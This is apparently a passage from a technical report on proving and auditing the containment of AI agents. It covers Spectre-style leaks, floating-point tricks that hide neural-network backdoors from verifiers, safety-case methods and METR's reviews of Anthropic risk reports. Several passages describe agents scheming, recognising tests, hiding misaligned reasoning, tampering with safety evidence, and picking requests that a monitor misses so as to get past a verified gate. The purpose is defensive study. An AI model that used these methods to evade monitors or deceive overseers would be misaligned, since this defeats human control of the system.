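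Murray and van Oorschot use the table example to show how this affects a proof. One could model the cache and correctly prove that the code changes only the parts of the cache that can hold i, the result or the table. On many modern processors that conclusion is false, because the processor may read beyond the end of the table and then discard the value it read.

They also discuss a proof that one program on an ARM processor cannot leak information to another. Its model doesn't include time, so the proof implicitly assumes that an attacker can't measure time. Other researchers had tested an earlier version of the model extensively against real ARM chips. But such tests compare only what the model represents, so they could not have revealed a timing leak.

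An auditor has to judge conformance with a particular property in mind, because a mismatch can invalidate a proof of one property without affecting another. ARM's manual says that some instructions produce an "UNKNOWN" value, which may vary from moment to moment, but the model uses one fixed value. Someone could use the model to prove that such an instruction always gives the same result, which would be wrong for real chips. Murray and van Oorschot think the mismatch is unlikely to affect the isolation proof, because the manual also forbids these values from revealing protected information.

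*Spectre is here to stay* (2019) reports that untrusted code could use Spectre to read all the memory in its own process, even when the programming language's rules forbade it. The developers of Chrome's JavaScript engine therefore stopped relying on the language to protect secrets, and Chrome began to run untrusted code in separate processes. The gate's developers should likewise keep the bank password out of any process that runs the agent's code, even if they have a proof that the language prevents the agent from reading it. A separate machine would be safer still, since Spectre can affect separate processes too.

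Researchers can now test processors for such leaks. *Revizor* (2021) describes a tool that generates random programs and looks for leaks not permitted by a contract, a precise statement of what a chip may reveal when it works ahead. When the contract permitted no leaks, the tool found a violation on a patched Intel chip within a few minutes. With a series of more permissive contracts, it found examples of all three known types of leak in a few hours on an ordinary desktop computer. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) applies this kind of testing to the boundaries between isolated programs. Like other fuzzing, this testing cannot show that a chip has no leaks left.

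A contract also makes the assumption easier to audit. Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 prevents leaks through timing, provided that the processor meets certain conditions. For every hidden store that affects speed, the kernel must be able to divide it between programs or reset it when switching between them. The kernel must also be able to delay the next program until a fixed time, so that the length of the reset reveals nothing. In earlier tests, x86 and ARM processors had no way to reset many of these stores. An experimental RISC-V design now has the necessary features, but an operator cannot assume that the proof will apply to an ordinary server.

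### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Proofs often assume exact arithmetic, but computers normally store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose the spending gate charges an agent $3 per million tokens (word fragments) an AI model produces, or $0.000003 per token. If c is a 32-bit floating-point number between 64 and 128, the nearest values it can take are about 0.0000076 apart. Adding the price of one token changes c by less than half that distance, so the result rounds back to the old value. Once c reaches $64, the agent can buy tokens one at a time forever without raising it. The gate's developers can avoid this by counting in whole millionths of a dollar.

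Neural networks are more exposed to rounding errors because they perform millions of calculations. A robustness proof for an image classifier shows that changing a particular image by less than a certain amount cannot change how the network classifies it. Most verifiers assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, so rounding may still let such a change alter the classification when the network runs.

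Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced false certificates for networks trained to be robust. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify that no permitted change would alter the network's answer, then found a permitted change that brought the network very close to a different answer. After tiny random adjustments, rounding errors changed the answer. The method worked on several implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs, each with its own pattern of rounding errors.

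An attacker who designs the network can go further and exploit rounding to hide a backdoor from the verifier. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built around the sum ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge number such as 2⁵⁵. The answer is 1 if the network adds the 1 last. If a verifier adds it to ω first, the 1 is lost in rounding and the answer is 0. The backdoor depends on this difference. In one design, a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner of an image activated it, although the network passed verification just as the original had. Zombori and colleagues found that a very small random change to the network's weights defeats this particular attack, but they expected others to be possible.

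Later attacks detect where the network is running. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) summarises work that the research team presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, so a network can use it to behave well in the verifier's environment and badly in the operator's. A network can also use differences in the order of additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, but (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2.

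This second trick can defeat even a verifier that allows for rounding by calculating lower and upper limits. If the verifier uses the second order, both limits are 2⁵³ + 2, which excludes the answer the deployed network gets using the first order. Szász's team has built a verifier that allows for different orders, but had not published it as of February 2026.

How much this matters without an attacker is a separate question. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. The certifier compares the network's score for its chosen answer with the score for each alternative. Suppose the gap is 5, and a change of size 1 to the image can reduce it by at most 10. A change of size 0.3 can then reduce the gap by at most 3, so the answer stays the same and the certifier approves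 the image.

For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. An automatic search found no ordinary test image with a false certificate for changes of the usual size. Murray then acted as an attacker, adding a million to each value in the last hidden layer of one network and cancelling this out in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding and then removing a million can erase small differences between scores.

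The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and at least 24 of these approvals were false. Similar attacks on two other networks produced at least 204 false approvals (2.5% of approved images) and 370 (7.9%). Because these attacks alter the network, an operator who trains it faces less risk from them than one who downloads it from an unknown source.

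To allow for this, Murray calculates an upper limit on the rounding error and requires a larger gap. If the limit were 0.01, the gap in the example would have to exceed 3.01. If it were 2.5, the gap would have to exceed 5.5, so the certifier would not certify the image. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had shown to be false, and on most of the networks it approved only slightly fewer images than before. Rocq has checked the theory behind it, but the certifier is a separate Python program, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory.

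## Recording and challenging assumptions in a safety case

A proof helps someone decide whether an AI agent may work with real files or money, but that person also needs to know which assumptions remain, how good the evidence for each one is, and who will act if one turns out to be false. A safety case puts all of this into a single argument.

### Where the proof fits

Suppose a company wants an agent to summarise the documents in a folder called /work. The same computer holds a list of salaries. The agent acts through a verified gate, similar to PocketFlow's loop, which is meant to open only files in /work. The company wants to claim that the agent will never obtain the contents of any other file. It could start from three smaller claims:

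1. Every event in the model obeys the gate's file rule.
2. Whenever the deployed agent opens a file, the model emits a matching event.
3. Every file that the rule permits is really in /work.

If all three claims are true, the agent never opens a file outside /work. The Dafny proof supports only the first. The second combines effect exclusivity with conformance, and the third is about the specification, so both need other evidence. If a safety case has a long proof under the first claim and only a sentence or two under the other two, an auditor should spend most of the time on those two.

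*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for applying safety cases to advanced AI, includes a separate step for justifying assumptions about the setting in which the AI will run. Developers first define the AI system and its setting, and then list the outcomes they consider unacceptable. Third, they justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that companies that fine-tune the AI will follow the terms of use. They then divide the system into parts, assess the risk from each part, and finally assess the risk from the parts acting together. This order makes sense because the later steps rely on those assumptions. For the file-reading agent, the third step would cover who can change the workspace folder and what else runs on the computer.

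### How notations mark assumptions

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a common notation for safety cases with three main elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence can be a test report or a checked proof, for example. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim.

An argument in CAE can also have a side-claim, which states when the step is valid. In the example, the three smaller claims are about opening files, but the main claim is about obtaining their contents. The step from one to the other needs the side-claim that the agent can obtain a file's contents only by opening the file. This is false if a colleague pastes the salary list into the agent's instructions. People are unlikely to find this gap by reading the proof, but it becomes fairly obvious when somebody has to write down the side-claim.

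Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the other widely used notation, marks an assumption with an oval labelled "A". Authors deliberately leave a GSN assumption unsupported, and it applies to the claim it is attached to and everything below that claim. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard file format for safety cases, also lets authors mark a claim as assumed, needing support or defeated.

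These symbols make assumptions easy to find, but they also let people avoid supporting an awkward claim by drawing it as an oval. If the company did this with "every file access passes through the gate", the most doubtful part of its case would have no evidence. It seems better to treat such a statement as a claim with evidence under it, and to keep the assumption symbol for things that someone outside the project has to ensure.

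### What aviation and security rules require

DO-333 (2011) is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Developers who want to use a formal analysis as evidence have to justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. They also have to describe and justify every assumption of the analysis, such as those about the target computer or the range of the input data. A proof can then replace some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C would otherwise require. Developers still have to test the software on the target hardware, because a proof about software cannot establish how the physical machine behaves, as Fetzer argued.

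Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the developer writes a document called a security target, which describes the threats to the product and how the product counters them. The document also lists assumptions, such as that the product is in a locked room or that its administrators are competent. These assumptions must be about the product's operating environment, so the developer cannot assume that the product has no faults. Each assumption must also match an objective that the customer is responsible for meeting. Evaluators check that they match, but accept the assumptions as true without testing them.

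This leaves customers to check the assumptions, and many never read the document. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 under requirements that assumed users were non-hostile and well managed. The certificate was accurate, but it gave little assurance about a computer exposed to attackers on the internet. It would give even less about a computer running an AI agent, because a containment proof has to cover the case where the agent itself is hostile.

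An operator can usefully combine the two rules by requiring every assumption to have a justification, as DO-333 does, and a named person who has to keep it true.

### A register for the file-reading agent

An assumption register is a table that does this. The one below covers the agent that summarises documents in /work, with one row for each of the six kinds of assumption.

| Assumption | Kind | Evidence | Owner | What would refute it | What happens then |
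|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts only valid proofs | Logic and tools | Proof rerun from source with a recorded version | Verification engineer | A soundness bug that affects this version | Rerun the proof on a repaired version |
| Every path the rule permits leads to a file in /work | Specification | Tests on paths such as "/work/../etc/passwd" | Gate's developers | A permitted path that leads elsewhere | Stop file access, correct the rule and redo the proof |
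| The compiled gate behaves as the model does | Model | Differential fuzzing, including simultaneous requests | Gate's developers | One run in which they differ | Withdraw the release |
| No tool or setting lets the agent open a file without the gate | Surroundings | Review of tools and sandbox settings | Security team | A file access in the operating system's log but not in the gate's | Stop the agent and treat the file as leaked |
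| The agent cannot find and exploit a flaw in the operating system | The AI | Attack trials with this AI model | Security team | A successful attack, or a switch to an untested AI model | Stop the agent until new trials are complete |
| Nobody puts confidential files in /work | The people | Training and a weekly search of the folder | Office manager | A confidential file in the folder | Remove it and check whether the agent read it |

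The fifth column is a good place for an auditor to start. If the owner of an assumption cannot name any observation that would refute it, nobody will notice when it becomes false. Somebody must also be able to make the observation. In the fourth row, for example, comparing the two logs works only if the operating system keeps its own log of file access and the agent cannot edit it.

The owner needs the authority to do what the last column requires. If the security team finds an unexplained file access at night but has to wait for a manager to stop the agent, the response will be slower than the register suggests.

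The fifth row probably has the weakest evidence. A failed attack shows only that one agent, with a certain amount of time and certain tools, did not find a way out. The company could rely less on this assumption by moving the salary list to another computer.

### Searching for defeaters

A register contains only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. To find others, people have to look for reasons the argument might be wrong. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes this search a required part of a safety case. Its aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which roughly means that no new information anyone can credibly expect would overturn the conclusion.

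Suppose /work contains an entry called "notes" that is a symbolic link, which sends any program that opens it to a different file. This one leads to the salary list. The gate sees the path /work/notes, which is permitted, and opens it. A reviewer can use the link to challenge different parts of the case:

- **The claim.** The reviewer has the agent read the salary list through the link, so the main claim is false.
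- **The argument.** The fact that a path starts with /work does not show that the file is in /work.
- **The evidence.** The tests of the file rule did not include any links, so they are weaker evidence than they seemed.

The developers then have to answer. They might show that the gate follows links before it checks a path, so the reviewer is mistaken. If the reviewer is right, they can change the gate or make a weaker claim. They can also leave the doubt in the case as a residual risk and explain why it is acceptable, though that would be hard here.

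Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The main claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on two others: that the AI would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, so the search for defeaters should include outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws. (They also tried to calculate a numerical confidence for part of the case, which proved difficult.)

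A serious search may produce more doubts than anyone can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by four factors: how much the doubt would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. In the file example, testing a symbolic link takes a few minutes and could refute the main claim, so it should come first. Searching for unknown flaws in Linux could also refute the claim but might take years.

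People also need to record what they find. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things to document about each defeater, grouped under who, what, when, where, why and how. A card for the symbolic link would include who found it and their expertise, the version of the gate, the affected component, the severity, and the repair and its limits. It would also state what should make the developers look at the problem again.

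Gohar and colleagues want the card to preserve objections that the developers rejected, along with the reasons. This is useful because a reason can stop being true. Suppose the developers dismissed the link objection because nobody could create links in /work. If the company later lets the agent unpack archives there, an archive could contain a link, and the old objection becomes valid. Someone who reads the card will know this, but would not learn it from a list of current problems.

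The evidence for the cards is still limited. Gohar and colleagues demonstrated them on two systems and left user studies for later, so nobody knows yet whether reviewers who use them find more faults.

### A worked case with 17 open defeaters

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through a larger example. RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people, wants an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The main danger in the example is that the agent might be scheming and could therefore put harmful code into the robots.

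RobotCorp began with Google DeepMind's published safety case, which argued that the AI model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm. That argument also relied on less obvious assumptions about oversight. A company that buys access to the model does not get DeepMind's oversight with it, so RobotCorp had to build its case mainly on its own controls.

The researchers looked for defeaters by checking the logic of the case, reviewing doubts about the original DeepMind case and holding a group brainstorming session. Their table lists 18. One concerned an assumption that treated oversight of AIs as equivalent to oversight of people, although AIs work faster and produce much more. The researchers withdrew that assumption and replaced it with stricter controls. The other 17 are open or unresolved, and the table marks none as resolved. Among them are these:

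- The AI may act faster than its overseers can respond.
- The case treats four protective properties as jointly sufficient, but one failure might defeat all four.
- An AI that recognises a test could change its behaviour during the test.
- Nobody has derived the target of a 1 in 10,000 risk that appears in the main claim.
- Employees may change how they work as they get used to the agent, in ways nobody can foresee.

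The researchers note that an open defeater means the case needs more evidence or argument, not that it will fail. In this example, the open defeaters changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in the controls and the safety case.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for simplifications in the argument and sorted them into three groups: those close enough to the truth for this decision, useful assumptions, and those that should count as defeaters. The same simplification can belong to different groups in different cases. If secrecy is the only concern for the file-reading agent, assuming that disks never fail is close enough to the truth, but assuming that there are no symbolic links is not.

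They draw two practical conclusions that apply beyond RobotCorp. One is that AI developers should supply each model with a list of the assumptions their safety claims depend on and the obligations these place on customers. Suppliers of safety-related components for cars, railways and industrial equipment already do this. Without such a list, every customer has to work out the assumptions alone, as RobotCorp did.

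An agent inside a company may also be able to interfere with the safety case. It could edit evidence, influence reviewers or make the case too complicated for the decision-maker to follow. The company with the file-reading agent should therefore keep its register and logs where the agent cannot write to them.

### How clearly AI developers state their assumptions

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the developer clearly states the assumptions behind its measures against loss of control, for example that the AI is not hiding its abilities during tests, or that its written reasoning is faithful to what it is doing. To meet the criterion fully, the developer must also justify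 the assumptions and report stress test results.

| Score for stating assumptions | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Meta |
| 10% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

DeepMind ranked first because its framework explicitly acknowledges that these measures require assumptions, though it does not state the assumptions behind each measure. Stelling and colleagues warn that they assessed published commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and that the scoring involves judgement. The criterion also covers only loss of control, so a developer with a low score may still have stated the assumptions behind its safeguards against misuse.

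Those safeguards have assumptions too, some of them very simple. A filter for dangerous requests can work only on conversations that pass through it, so a safety case that relies on the filter needs an assumption much like effect exclusivity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a very large number of conversations did not pass through the filters. An assumption register could have included this assumption and listed the count of unfiltered conversations as the observation that would refute it.

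### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue in detail that particular models pose little risk. METR has reviewed several of them, with access to some unpublished evidence.

The first report concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would carry out sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions they expected their assessment to depend on. Several concerned the AI's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. An AI penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and people who monitor its reasoning will then learn less. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found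 that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

This example shows how a list of assumptions can help. Anthropic already had the relevant information, but a direct question led it to check. METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed, so it arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published.

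METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, and its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this but thought that a model might never need to write down a simple misaligned aim. It also recommended that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. The fifth column of the register has the same purpose.

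In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which is about Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers again agreed that the risk was very low. But they marked their view as "Uncertain" on one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. They thought the model might recognise that the test scenarios were artificial, and they knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

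METR also found a missing assumption. Anthropic had listed the claims that would determine whether its conclusion also applied to similar future models. METR wanted the list to include the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale in a way that gives it greater opportunities for sabotage, for example because of weaker safeguards. This assumption is about the deployment setting, and Anthropic cannot make it true by improving its own safeguards.

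A third review shows that a conclusion can be right even if the case for it is weak. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the AI could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer on offer was a probability below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it whether they thought the probability was 1% or 49%.

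Five employees had at first given a different answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four chose the lowest category and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the AI met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Its agreement rested largely on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the AI was automating a dangerous field.

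The value of such reviews depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. Anthropic had the right to veto both the review of the survey and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it did not veto or redact either one. The second review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Both reviews began before Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

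METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was less reassuring. It accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The reviewers had gained access to more evidence, but readers still had to take much of it on trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reports that it has not asked for one.

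### Do safety cases confirm what people already believe?

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the accident.

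Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When the main contractor handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but the customer accepted the work as complete.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to discount evidence that it isn't. Engineers already try to build safe systems and usually believe they have succeeded, so a safety analysis is most useful if it tries to show how the system could be unsafe.

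A formal proof could make the problem worse. It is unusually strong evidence for one part of the case, and people who already believe the system is safe may feel little need to examine the rest. The announcement about SP1, for example, claimed more than the proofs established.

Defeaters are meant to answer Leveson's objection by giving someone the job of proving the case wrong. METR's reviews are some evidence that this can work. An early version of its first review listed six significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had made changes. The correction about training pressure probably happened only because METR asked.

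But the search for defeaters can also become paperwork. Developers can choose friendly reviewers, record only the doubts they can easily answer, or dismiss the others without giving a reason. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor documentation makes it possible to game audits and create false confidence. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case had a list of open hazards, but it did not help because the work went ahead regardless.

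An open defeater must therefore have consequences. RobotCorp put off its decision to deploy, but it is a fictional company and faced no commercial pressure to go ahead. A real company could commit to such a delay before it knows which doubts will turn up. For the file-reading agent, the rule might be that the salary list stays on another computer until somebody has resolved every serious defeater to the claim that the agent cannot read it.

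## Estimating the risk that an assumption is false

Someone deciding whether an agent may handle money or private files may want a figure for the risk. A proof cannot supply one by itself, because its assumptions may be false. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses the same problem in scientific reports that put the chance of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. It points out that such a figure is the chance of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound.

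### The part of the risk that a proof removes

Let A be the statement that all of a proof's assumptions are true. Then, reading the vertical bar as "given that":

P(failure) = P(failure | A) × P(A) + P(failure | not A) × P(not A)

A perfect proof reduces P(failure | A), the chance of failure when every assumption holds, to zero. The total chance of failure is then the chance that some assumption is false multiplied by the chance of failure in that case. Proving more theorems about the same model does not change either number.

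Suppose the company with the file-reading agent thinks there is a 2% chance that one of its assumptions is false. If one is, the agent has a 10% chance of finding the salary list by accident within a year. The risk for the year is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. Now suppose a more capable agent searches for a false assumption and is certain to reach the list if there is one. The risk rises to 0.02, or 1 in 50, although the gate, the proof and the company's confidence in its assumptions haven't changed.

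The proof can still be worth having. If an unverified gate had a 3% chance of letting the first agent through because of an ordinary bug, the total risk without the proof would be 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.002, or about 3.1%. The proof would remove more than 90% of that risk.

A false assumption also affects every copy of a system at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same gate, each with a risk of 0.002. On average, two will lose their salary lists. But if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, there is a 98% chance that none will and a 2% chance that about 100 will. With agents that search, all 1,000 would lose their lists in that 2% case. An operator who looks only at its own risk will not see this, but an insurer or a regulator should.

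When an argument puts a risk at almost zero, the chance that the argument is flawed can easily add more risk than the argument estimates. In Ord and colleagues' main example, a report estimates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Doubt about an argument could also lower a risk estimate, but a proof puts the risk at zero, so doubt about a proof can only raise it.

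"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk argument into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. One of its examples of a modelling error is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. A proof checker almost eliminates errors of calculation but cannot detect an omission like this.

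If containment layers fail in the same way as modern aircraft, most of P(not A) comes from the specification and the surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

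### Combining several assumptions

Suppose a proof has five assumptions and an auditor is 99% confident in each. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. Even if they are not independent, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false, which is 5%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 95%. It is exactly 95% if no two can be false together, and 99% if the only thing that could make any of them false would make all five false.

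Assuming independence does little harm when every assumption has to be true and the doubts are small. The number of assumptions matters more. With 20 assumptions at 99% each, the lower bound on the probability that all of them are true is 80%. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem with a fragment of their cyberattack safety case that had only seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment's claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they thought would be very hard to achieve for judgements about uncertain future events.

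Shared causes matter much more when one safeguard is supposed to back up another. Suppose the agent can reach the salary list only if the gate and the sandbox are both flawed, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both exist is 1 in 10,000. But if the main reason to doubt either one is a possible flaw in the kernel they share, the chance is close to 1 in 100, about 100 times what the assumption of independence would suggest.

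Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a real case. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system judged healthier was in charge. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The backup therefore depended on the same mistaken idea of a healthy computer as the system it was backing up. (The plane landed safely in Amsterdam.)

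### A tested monitor backed by a verified gate

The main result in Littlewood and Rushby's paper concerns backups so simple that they might have no design faults. One example is the hard-wired secondary system for shutting down the reactor at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. The primary shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults.

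An agent could have a similar arrangement. Let channel A be an AI monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and let channel B be a small verified gate. Either can block a request. One cannot normally multiply the failure rates of two such channels, because requests that are difficult for one are often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby instead use the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one request on which it would fail. Their argument has four steps:

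1. If B is perfect, the system never fails. A failure therefore requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, whichever request arrives. Learning that it is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on a randomly chosen request.
4. So the chance that the system fails on that request is at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

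If there is a 1% chance that the gate is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 harmful requests. It depends on several conditions:

- The requests are a random sample of real use, and the tests that measured A's failure rate used the same mix.
- "Perfect" means that B never has a critical failure. A valid proof is not enough, because the specification may be wrong.
- The channels share very little machinery. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for causes that could defeat both channels. With their suggested value of 10⁻⁵, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.
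- The assessor knows both numbers, or at least has no reason to think that if one is worse than expected, the other will be too. (They use the same allowance to absorb doubts of this kind.)

An adversary breaks the first condition by choosing the requests. An agent that finds a request the monitor always misses can send that one, which raises A's failure rate from 0.001 to 1. Step 3 also fails, because an agent that knows of a flaw in the gate will look for a request that both exploits the flaw and gets past the monitor. The two failures are then no longer independent.

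Step 1 still holds because no request can defeat a perfect gate. The risk from an adversary is therefore at most the probability that the gate is imperfect, which is 1%. This is a thousand times the figure for one random request. The 1% bound applies only if "perfect" includes effect exclusivity, because an agent that can bypass the gate doesn't need to find a fault in it.

The advantage of the smaller figure also shrinks as harmful requests accumulate. After 10,000 random harmful requests, the monitor has almost certainly missed at least one, so the bound on the chance of at least one failure is again about 1%. For an agent that will run for years, reducing the probability that the gate is imperfect therefore helps more than slightly improving the monitor.

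It is hard to say how low that probability can go. Littlewood and Rushby thought values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 were credible, but acknowledged that nobody had experience of assessing such small probabilities. The IronSpec researchers found ten specification faults in six verified systems. Even 1 in 100 therefore seems optimistic for a new containment layer, although many such faults would not let an agent escape.

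Testing can add to the confidence that a proof provides. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing, if nothing else is known about it. If assessors were already 95% confident that it had no critical faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a critical failure. This calculation also requires tests that resemble real use. It does not apply to an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or after the operator switches to a new AI model.

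### The case against numerical confidence

All these calculations need probabilities that somebody has to estimate. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They found examples in which nine of the methods gave implausible results. For the other three, they had no published example suitable for the test. Three of their cases are especially relevant to containment:

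- **A bad result disappears among good ones.** An argument covered 21 hazards. When the evidence for one of them became very poor, the score for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still accepted the system. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08 and the method rejected it.
- **An incomplete list hardly matters.** They reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A method like this could approve an agent that almost certainly has a way around its gate.
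- **Paperwork counts as competence.** One method asks whether a second person checked the list of hazards and whether information exists about the competence of the staff. Two engineers known to be incompetent could earn the highest score, because information about their competence does exist.

Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that assessors have to enter, and warned that people may trust a precise result more than they should. This criticism applies to the company's 2% and 10%, which are guesses. They did not fault probability theory itself, so the decomposition of risk, which follows from its axioms, still holds.

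Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. An assessor would then reject the argument with one very poor piece of evidence before any calculation could hide that weakness. This answers the first two counterexamples, but it also means that the assessment depends mostly on the yes-or-no judgement of soundness. Bloomfield and Rushby see the numbers as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments or deciding where more evidence is worth the effort.

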